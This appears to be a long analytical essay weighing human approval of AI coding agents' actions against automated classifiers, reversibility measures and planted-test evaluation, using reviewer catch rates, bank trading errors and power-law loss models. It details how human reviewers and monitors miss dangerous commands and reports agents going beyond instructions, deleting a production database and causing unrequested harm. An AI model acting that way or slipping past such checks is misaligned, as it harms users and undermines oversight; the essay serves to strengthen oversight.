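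Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted cases. One group of images went to two observers. Another went to a single observer, who used the time saved to view extra images that all contained a target, raising the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. The single observers found more targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and their sensitivity was about the same as that of the pairs. Chen and Howe didn't recommend a clinical trial. But with only seven pairs in each experiment, they could have missed a modest difference.

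Adding more people can make the result worse if the group decides by majority. In data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51 per cent of cancerous cells when 10 per cent of the images were cancerous. Because the typical person was more often wrong than right about these cells, larger groups missed more of them. Letting any one person veto a proposal avoids this problem. At Anthropic's catch rate of 13.6 per cent, and if people decide independently, requiring a majority of three to refuse would stop 5 per cent of dangerous commands, while letting any one of the three refuse would stop 36 per cent.

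Whether a second reviewer is worth paying can depend on how much the two reviewers' catches overlap. If each catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands independently, together they stop 25 per cent. But if all reviewers notice the same tenth of dangerous commands and each independently catches only 4 per cent of the rest, each still catches 13.6 per cent on average, but the pair stops only 17 per cent. In the running example, a second reviewer who makes 2,000 false rejections costs up to 550,000 dollars a year. That reviewer removes another 1.2 million dollars of expected loss if the two are independent, but only about 350,000 dollars with the overlap, so the company can lose money by adding one.

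### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used software agents at work. Few of them watched an agent while it ran, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Those who did look skimmed it. They noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as a task that was taking unusually long.

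They put more effort into the stages before and after. Beforehand, some wrote standing instructions, listed commands the agent must never run, or confined it to an isolated environment. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces. Afterwards they reviewed the results, but often took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed the plan if the plan looked right, or that the code was correct if the tests passed. In areas they didn't know well, some simply trusted the agent, and one took agreement between two agents as a sign that both were right.

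Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could fully check. That is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, because a developer who finds a bug the next morning can still fix it. The shortcuts help much less with irreversible actions. Reviewing the code afterwards won't restore a deleted database, and tests can pass while the agent sends customer records to the wrong address.

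A developer who writes a list of forbidden commands refuses dangerous actions in advance, while thinking about danger, and doesn't have to notice them when the AI proposes them. But the list covers only the dangers that the developer thought of.

Some developers were much stricter. One said he read and approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. The same people could be careful with an established system but let the agent run freely on a prototype. Catch rates therefore probably differ widely between tasks as well as between people, and a single rate for "human reviewers" would not show this.

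The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers also worked there, and most of the 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now work for much longer without help, which gives people more to watch and probably makes skimming more common.

### Whether real dangers stand out more

Defenders of the veto can reply that a planted command is a poor substitute for a real disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error by assuming that people rarely misjudge the actions that matter most, which is sometimes plausible. An order to shut down two thousand machines looks alarming, and a developer who knows those machines would probably pause before approving it.

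But Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous too, and the testers approved most of them. A command that causes a larger loss also doesn't always look worse. The one that deleted PocketOS's production database identified its target only by a string of letters and digits. The defenders would need evidence that catch rates rise with the size of the loss, and Anthropic's single average for all the commands can't provide it.

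### Whether stakes and expertise help

Another reply is that people pay more attention when the consequences are real and the work is their profession. Kunar and colleagues found some support for this. In one experiment, half the participants read a neutral passage about breast screening, and the other half read one that stressed the danger of missed cancers and said careful searching might help save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no detectable rise in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, and signing a pledge to do one's best made no difference in the same mammogram task.

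In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancer still appeared in only about 1 per cent of mammograms. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

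The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. The laboratory session was a single sitting of about three hours, and no patient depended on it. Those differences should have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, yet they did worse there. At least some of the missed cancers were visible, because all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 in the laboratory. High stakes and long training therefore don't remove the prevalence effect.

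The study also partly supports the case for human review, because these radiologists caught 70 per cent of rare cancers, about five times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. But finding cancer was their whole job, whereas a developer who sees a permission prompt is usually trying to finish something else. The radiologists' catch rate also came with false alarms on 20 per cent of the healthy cases. In the running example, a reviewer with both rates would prevent 7 million dollars of expected loss from the worst proposal and lose nearly 4 million in benefits. After wages, the review would still be worth about 2.9 million dollars a year.

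### Whether a low catch rate is enough

The defenders' best reply is that, even on the sceptics' figures, a poor reviewer is worth having if the loss is large enough. In the running example, a 13.6 per cent chance of stopping the 10-million-dollar loss is worth 1.36 million dollars a year. If the reviewer catches none of the smaller harms and, like Anna and Ben, wrongly refuses 2,000 good proposals, those refusals cost 400,000 dollars, on top of 150,000 in wages.

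| Chance of stopping the worst proposal | Expected loss prevented (dollars) | Value of review (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 17% (early in a session) | 1,700,000 | 1,150,000 |
| 13.6% (average) | 1,360,000 | 810,000 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 500,000 | −50,000 |

The reply works for the average tester but narrowly fails for a tired one. The margin depends on how often the reviewer refuses good proposals. Claude Code users refuse 3 per cent of all permission prompts. If the reviewer refused good proposals at that rate, costs would rise to 744,000 dollars and the catch rate needed to break even would rise from 5.5 to 7.4 per cent. But a reviewer who approves prompts after a two-second glance costs far less than the 1.50 dollars assumed for each review.

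The size of the loss matters as much as the catch rate. With 2,000 false rejections and a 13.6 per cent catch rate, review pays only if the worst proposal would cost more than about 4 million dollars, or 11 million if the catch rate is 5 per cent. A company whose worst plausible loss is 500,000 dollars can't justify such a reviewer solely by the chance of preventing that loss.

If more prompts lower the catch rate, a company can raise it by asking people less often. Fifty prompts about irreversible actions would probably get more attention on their own than scattered among thousands of prompts about file listings, partly because dangerous proposals would make up a larger share of what people see. The company would then depend on whatever decides which prompts people see.

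Even when a poor reviewer is worth the cost, most of the danger remains. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the worst proposal still carries an expected loss of 8.64 million dollars a year. If that loss is a destroyed archive, a tested backup that the agent can't reach would save far more than the reviewer does.

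## Whether the veto has to be held by a person

If one proposal in 100,000 would cost 10 million dollars, stopping it is worth 10 million dollars whether a person or a program does it. So critics can accept all the defenders' claims about heavy tails and still conclude that software should hold the veto, or that companies should spend the money on making mistakes reversible.

### The same commands, checked by software

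Anthropic showed its paid testers 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 143 of them, and an automated check, a classifier based on a language model, blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier's block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can block an agent's actions. Some actions skip it, such as reading files and editing files in the project folder, where version control can undo changes. For the rest, a model first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve.

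In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, from about 7 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two passes together could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

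At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier would block about 400 good proposals a year in the running example, compared with 2,000 for Anna or Ben. Each block also tends to be less disruptive than a human refusal, because the agent immediately receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

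### What a second check adds

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person who reviews what the classifier allows can help only with the 116 commands it missed. The testers refused six of those, or about 5 per cent, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

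The testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent therefore overstates what they would add to the classifier, because nearly all of their refusals fell on commands that the classifier also blocked. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too.

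In the running example, a reviewer with a 13.6 per cent chance of stopping the worst proposal is worth 1.36 million dollars a year when there is no other check. Behind the classifier, the same reviewer adds only 57,000 dollars, which doesn't cover the 150,000 dollars in wages for reviewing everything. If false rejections cost another 400,000 dollars, the reviewer is worth the expense only when the worst proposal would cost more than about 97 million dollars, compared with about 4 million without the classifier.

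A company that already has reviewers like these would gain a lot from adding the classifier, which caught 88 per cent of the commands they approved, but one that already has the classifier would gain little from adding the reviewers.

With only six refusals, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. People who know the system they are protecting may also do better than the experiment suggests. The planted commands were clearly dangerous from their text, which is all the classifier needs. A person's advantage is knowing things the text leaves out, such as whose data a folder holds.

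The classifier's errors on the 52 real actions suggest that this advantage exists. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If a user says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, whereas the user knows what they meant. Some of the 52 actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people may well have caught some of the roughly nine that the classifier missed, but Anthropic doesn't say how many.

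### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions from real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious unrequested harm, against the 6.3 per cent already given for manual approval. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester experiment, this comparison covers real work, but it can't show which mode is safer overall because it includes only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 6.3 per cent of those are harmful, that makes 63 harmful sessions. If they flag 4,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious, and 2.4 per cent of those are harmful, that makes 96. Auto mode would then have a higher rate of harm across all sessions despite its lower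 rate among flagged ones. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or grade a random sample of all sessions.

Users also chose their own mode. People working on production systems may prefer to approve each action, in which case manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if approval helped. Or people who choose manual approval may be more careful in general, which would make manual approval look better than it is. Assigning modes at random would remove this problem.

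### Citigroup's mistaken order

Banks have used both kinds of veto for years, and an error at Citigroup in London tested them together on 2 May 2022. A trader meant to sell 58 million dollars' worth of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order to sell shares worth 444 billion dollars. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the firm and described what happened in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

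| What happened | Value of shares in dollars |
|---|---|
| Trader meant to sell | 58 million |
| Trader entered | 444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 248 billion |
| Trading system rejected | 7 billion |
| Selling algorithm received | 189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended during the sale | 163 billion |
| Algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | 1.4 billion |

The order set off 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, which no trader can override, and the rest were soft warnings. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A second window then showed the remaining total, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

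The hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately and stopped any order above 2 billion dollars. They stopped 58 of the 349 orders, but the other 291 were small enough to pass. London had no hard limit on the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. Both regulators concluded that such a limit would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup has since set one at 4 billion dollars, which is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would rarely block normal trading.

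The people whose job was to watch for such errors also failed to stop this one in time. A desk covering for absent colleagues did not act on 284 alerts about large orders, and another team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after it was over. The trader noticed at 09:07, when a separate risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares where there should have been a bet in favour, and cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. European share indices had dropped sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

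The case is strong evidence that a fixed limit can work where a confirmation window fails. It is weaker evidence against human review in general, because the person who approved the order had just made the mistake and expected the order to be correct. The automatic controls also depended on people to set the limits, and in London nobody had set the most important one.

### Making mistakes reversible

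The loss was fairly small partly because the algorithm was spreading the sale over the day. When the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold less than 1 per cent of the 189 billion dollars' worth of shares it had received. If it had sold everything at once, the trader would have had nothing left to cancel. Companies can deliberately arrange this sort of protection so that fewer actions need a veto.

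In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action fully restorable if it meets three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it.

Backups meet the first condition. Before every destructive action, *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for safer agents, saves enough of the earlier state to undo it. A deletion is then reversible as long as the agent can't also delete the copy. But restoring a backup can destroy work others have done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and restoring the original file erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits had changed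 the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent works on copies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes one in Claude Code that restricts access to files and the network, which means fewer approval prompts. If the agent ruins everything inside, its owner can throw the copies away and start again. The irreversible step comes when the work leaves the sandbox, so a person can review one finished result instead of hundreds of commands. Anthropic warns that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability, and that any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

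Spending limits can keep a loss small enough for the owner to cover from savings, though they don't recover the money. Waghmare and Sufi would let an agent work within a pre-approved budget when a known follow-up step can correct a mistake at limited cost. The limit has to apply to the total spent, since Citigroup's limit of $2 billion per order still let through 291 orders worth a combined $196 billion.

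A delay before deletion, like the 48 hours that Railway now applies to backups as well as live data, gives people time to notice that something is missing. If they notice in time in 95 per cent of cases, the delay prevents 95 per cent of the loss, though not the disruption. It does little to protect an archive that nobody opens for months.

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a few customers first and extends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. A fault that would cost 10 million dollars across all customers might cost 100,000 dollars if it reaches only 1 per cent of them before the company withdraws the change. This works only if the fault shows up early, and a change that slowly corrupts records may look fine at every stage.

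These measures greatly reduce the loss that a veto could still prevent. Suppose a backup in the running example works 95 per cent of the time and restoring it costs 50,000 dollars. The expected loss from the worst proposal falls from 10 million dollars to about 550,000. Adding the classifier lowers it to about 60,000, and a reviewer like Anthropic's testers would lower it by only about 3,000 more.

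### What nobody can take back

A backup doesn't help once an agent has sent private records to a stranger. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing "undo" in terms of consequences, because restoring a file on one computer doesn't retract a version that the company has already released. Restoring files also can't reverse a payment to someone who won't return it, or remove a dose of medicine that a patient has swallowed.

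Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. They judged that 333 have no outside effect, such as tools that only read data, and labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, about half of the new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the rest were more severe. The count also doesn't reflect how often agents use each tool, which may be why the share of irreversible tools is so much higher than the 0.8 per cent of actions that Anthropic classed as irreversible.

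Even research on agents rarely includes a way to undo effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and fewer still included a way to reverse something like a payment.

Several designs therefore reserve the remaining cases for people. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that protects company networks. The agent may take only reversible steps on its own, such as isolating an email or ending a login session. It must also write a script for undoing each step it proposes. A person must authorise permanent steps, such as wiping data. *Parallax* likewise calls for human approval of irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

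This division doesn't always save much human attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded tasks and found that a reversibility rule would have required a person's approval for 1,904 of 8,761 actions. That is slightly more than the 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Allowing for saved copies of files removed only one approval request, because few actions changed private files.

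### Reasons to keep a person

An automated check may fail in the same cases as the agent it checks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would also have given.

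Anthropic's classifier and the agent it checks are both versions of Claude, so this worry is reasonable. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier should help, but it gives the classifier no new facts. The tester experiment can't settle this, because the experimenters wrote the dangerous commands. But if an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, a similar model might make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues studied exam questions and job applications, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller for dangerous commands.

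Simple controls can fail together too. On the morning of Citigroup's error, a feed of market prices was down. The trader's screen therefore used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58 million, close enough to the expected figure to reassure the trader. The missing prices also kept the warning about the basket's total size from displaying the total. The trader discovered the error through a system that measured the result in another way. That check was useful because it had a separate source of information, which a second program can also have but a person reading the same screen as the software lacks.

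Another difficulty is that people don't write rules for dangers they haven't imagined. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than 20 rules about what to block, and users can add their own, but when losses are heavy-tailed, adding a rule after the first disaster may be too late. People also overlook unfamiliar dangers, as the earlier evidence on rare targets suggests, but they can refuse a proposal because they haven't seen a good reason to approve it, as Kelsey did with thalidomide. Software can follow a similar policy. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible and asks for approval, which somebody then has to give or refuse.

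Responsibility also matters. Mitchell and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system or reverse what it has done. But responsibility doesn't require a person to approve every action. The regulators fined Citigroup's London firm over 60 million pounds in total, largely for missing limits and poor monitoring. A manager who sets the limits can answer for them, and may have more real control than an employee who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day. People harmed by an action also need somewhere to complain, and *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a customer should be able to challenge an agent's action without access to the company's internal tools.

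If a classifier handles all the ordinary cases, the person who receives the few hard ones may no longer know the system well enough to judge them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents.

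According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan. Yet Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. That advice makes sense only if careful owners catch far more than the testers did, or if they review so few actions that even a low catch rate justifies the effort.

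The second condition is easy to meet. Suppose a company in the running example sends a person only the year's 800 irreversible proposals. Reviewing them costs 1,200 dollars, and wrongly refusing 2 per cent of them costs at most another 3,200. If the worst proposal is among the 800, a reviewer who catches only 5 per cent of what the classifier misses removes about 57,000 dollars of expected loss. The reviewer is therefore worth paying to check the irreversible proposals, though not to check every proposal.

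### A reviewer with limited attention

Sending fewer proposals to a person may also make that person better at catching the dangerous ones. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 possible actions by a coding agent. Most were hard cases, and Turan had labelled each one as safe, in need of approval, or unacceptable. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

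The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C actions and then tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of a correct decision is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, for example, the chance falls by two percentage points with each review after the 25th, until it reaches 20 per cent at the 65th. Sending too few actions lets dangerous ones through unreviewed, and sending too many tires the reviewer.

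| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, review is safest when between 64 and 72 per cent of the actions reach the reviewer, but the gain depends on which actions are sent. Suppose C = 25 and one dangerous action is equally likely to come at any point. A reviewer who sees all 125 actions has about a 48 per cent chance of stopping it. One who sees only 80 has about a 65 per cent chance if the dangerous action is among them. If software picks the 80 at random, the chance falls to 41 per cent, which is worse than reviewing everything. Sending fewer actions helps only if the dangerous one is at least 75 per cent likely to be among those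 sent.

Turan's result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and the peak follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse as they review more. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real people to measure the curve. Refusals by Anthropic's testers fell from about 17 to 5 per cent, which fits the general idea. It doesn't support the model's numbers, because a fresh reviewer in the model is always right, whereas the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

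It is also unclear which actions should count as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. A company that wants people to review only the risky proposals must first decide how much risk it will accept, and two sensible managers could send very different numbers of proposals for review.

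## How to judge a reviewer who seldom rejects anything

A reviewer who approves 799 of 800 proposals may be checking a careful agent's work properly, or may be clicking "approve" without reading. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review that only appears to keep humans in control.

A low rejection rate is more informative if the company knows how often the agent is wrong. When a share h of proposals is harmful and the reviewer vetoes a smaller share r, the catch rate is at most r/h. In the running example, one proposal in 100 is harmful, so a reviewer who vetoes one in 1,000 catches at most a tenth of the harmful ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing these two rates, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

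To make this comparison, someone other than the reviewer has to find out how often the agent is wrong, perhaps by rechecking a random sample of approved proposals. The comparison also doesn't account for severity, since a reviewer who catches a tenth of the harmful proposals may catch the worst one. And if only one proposal in 100,000 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer of 100,000 proposals a year will veto nothing in about 11 months out of 12.

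### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy is also a poor guide to a reviewer's value. In the running example, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.0 per cent of the time but prevents no losses. Anna is right 97.9 per cent of the time and Ben 97.1 per cent, yet Ben is worth about 7.5 million dollars a year.

The best-known evidence on people working with AI consists mostly of such averages. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23.

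When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy and people with 55 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answers reached 69 per cent. With photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

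A reviewer who can only add vetoes to a classifier's blocks can't lower the catch rate, though they can add false rejections. By contrast, in over 95 per cent of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision and could overrule a correct answer from the AI. This difference matters if a critic of human vetoes applies their findings to Anthropic's experiment, in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did.

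The averages also provide almost no information about rare, severe errors. Many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally, and some used as few as 15 images. Even an experiment with 500 cases would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of including an event that happens once in 100,000 cases.

Suppose adding a person to 100,000 decisions causes 1,000 extra mistakes, at 100 dollars per mistake, but also brings a 5 per cent chance of preventing a 10-million-dollar loss. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, yet the expected loss falls by 400,000 dollars. Vaccaro and colleagues say that people may be worth including even where AI is more accurate, if they reduce rare but very costly errors, and they recommend measures that weight errors by cost. Their data don't show whether people reduce such errors.

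In a later analysis of newer systems, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the task, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. The averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they also don't measure the value of a veto over a rare disaster.

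### How many cases it takes

One could instead wait for real disasters and see whether the reviewer stops them. If a disastrous proposal comes once in 100,000, the chance of meeting at least one among N proposals is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^N

The chance that N proposals include at least one disastrous one reaches 95 per cent when N is about 300,000, which is three years of proposals in the running example. Even then, a single disastrous proposal gives a catch rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. To measure the rate to within ten percentage points, the company might need about 100 disastrous proposals, which would take a century to arrive.

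Planted tests are a much faster way to measure a reviewer's miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when m is about 3/n, so after n tests without a miss, we can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Bringing this upper limit down to 1 per cent takes 300 tests without a miss. With one miss in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

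Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers of such a trial should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a company that reports a year without incidents.

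### Why past losses usually look too small

Past losses are also a poor guide to a reviewer's performance. If disasters in the running example arrive at random, once a year on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that a given year has none. Without review, losses in such a year would be 189,000 dollars, less than 2 per cent of the average annual loss.

This kind of underestimate is usual under a power law. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that most records contain too few of the rare events that largely determine the average. When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, about 1/α of long records have an average loss below the true average.

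| | α = 1.1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long records with too low an average | 91% | 67% |
| Average in a typical record of 1,000 losses, compared with the true average | 55% | 96% |

If the tail is very heavy, longer records improve the estimate of the average loss only slowly. At α = 1.1, the average in a typical record of 10,000 losses is still only about 64 per cent of the true average. The few records that contain an enormous loss give an average that is far too high, which balances the many that give one that is too low. If α is 1 or below, the true average is infinite and every record understates it.

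A manager who pays reviewers according to past losses may reward neglect. Suppose each reviewer handles 20,000 proposals a year, and one proposal in 100,000 is disastrous. A reviewer who approves everything has an 82 per cent chance of a year without a disaster, compared with 96 per cent for a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the disastrous proposals. If a year without a disaster earns a bonus, both will usually get it, though the first does much less work.

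Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue that people judged only on past performance have an incentive to hide tail risks. They propose that anyone who may harm others should share in the harm. This suits a developer who reviews their own agent, but a security officer who shared the losses and none of the benefits would have even more reason to refuse good proposals.

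### A test with planted proposals

Other industries already test the people who check for rare dangers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratories don't. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in their agents' work and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

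A company could test its own reviewers as follows:

1. Before the test, list the kinds of harm to cover, estimate the loss from each, and decide what result would be too poor to justify the review.
2. Write dangerous proposals at several levels of severity and mix them into ordinary work, making sure that approving one does nothing.
3. Record the catch rate at each level. Have an expert recheck a random sample of real proposals to find the rate of false rejections.
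4. Multiply each catch rate by the expected loss at that level, then subtract the cost of false rejections and reviews.
5. Repeat the calculation with different assumptions about the tail.

The company should include severe proposals among the planted ones far more often than they occur naturally, because a realistic sample of 300 would probably include none of the worst kind. The weighting in the fourth step corrects for this overrepresentation. Planted proposals should still be a small part of the day's work, since frequent ones may make reviewers more alert than usual.

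The third step matters because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, combine the two rates in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who catches 50 per cent of dangerous proposals and refuses 1 per cent of good ones has a d′ of about 2.3, and so does one who catches 80 per cent of dangerous proposals and refuses 7 per cent of good ones. The second reviewer is stricter but no better at telling dangerous proposals from good ones. With 100 dangerous cases and 100 good ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example, so a small test can't reliably separate reviewers of similar skill.

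Suppose a third reviewer, Clara, reviews all 100,000 proposals in the running example. The company plants 100 dangerous proposals at each of the three levels of loss. Clara catches 20 of those that would cost 100 dollars, 50 of those that would cost 10,000 dollars, and 70 of those that would cost 10 million dollars. She also refuses 2 per cent of good proposals, which costs 396,000 dollars, and her reviews cost 150,000 dollars.

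By number, Clara catches about 20 per cent of the year's harmful proposals. Weighted by severity, she catches

(0.2 × 99,000 + 0.5 × 90,000 + 0.7 × 10,000,000) / 10,189,000 ≈ 69 per cent

The company can then replace the invented losses with power laws that have a minimum of 100 dollars, while still assuming 1,000 harmful proposals a year. In this version, Clara catches 20 per cent of proposals that would cost up to 1,000 dollars, 50 per cent of those that would cost between 1,000 and 100,000 dollars, and 70 per cent of those that would cost more.

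| Assumed losses | Expected loss in a year (dollars) | Severity-weighted catch rate | Value of review (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10,189,000 | 69% | 6,519,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 54% | 46,000 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 300,000 | 30% | −456,000 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 200,000 | 23% | −500,000 |

Clara could be very valuable or a waste of money given the same test results. Even the small surplus at α = 1.1 depends on counting losses that may be larger than the company could suffer. If no loss can exceed 10 million dollars, the surplus becomes a deficit of about 175,000 dollars.

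Chance in the test results matters less than the assumption about how large losses could be. After 70 catches in 100 tests, Clara's true catch rate for the worst proposals could be anywhere from about 60 to 78 per cent, which changes the first row by at most about a million dollars. Planting thousands more proposals would narrow that range, but the company would learn more by investigating the size of its possible losses. A company that reports only "69 per cent" leaves out its assumption about those losses.

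Clara's score also covers only the proposals that reach her. Suppose automated monitors flag 90 per cent of dangerous actions, a filter passes half of those to Clara, and she catches 70 per cent of what she sees. Together they stop 31.5 per cent of dangerous actions. To measure this, the company has to plant flaws throughout the agent's work, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. They report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week and people read about 50 of them, so the filtering can matter far more than the readers' skill.

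### Dangers nobody thought to plant

The main weakness of planted tests is that somebody has to imagine each danger first. Gan and Gan warn that these tests measure only how well a reviewer detects the kinds of error they contain. Suppose half of the expected loss comes from kinds of mistake nobody has thought of, and Clara would catch 5 per cent of those. Her overall rate for severe losses would then be 37.5 per cent instead of 70, and no planted test could reveal the difference.

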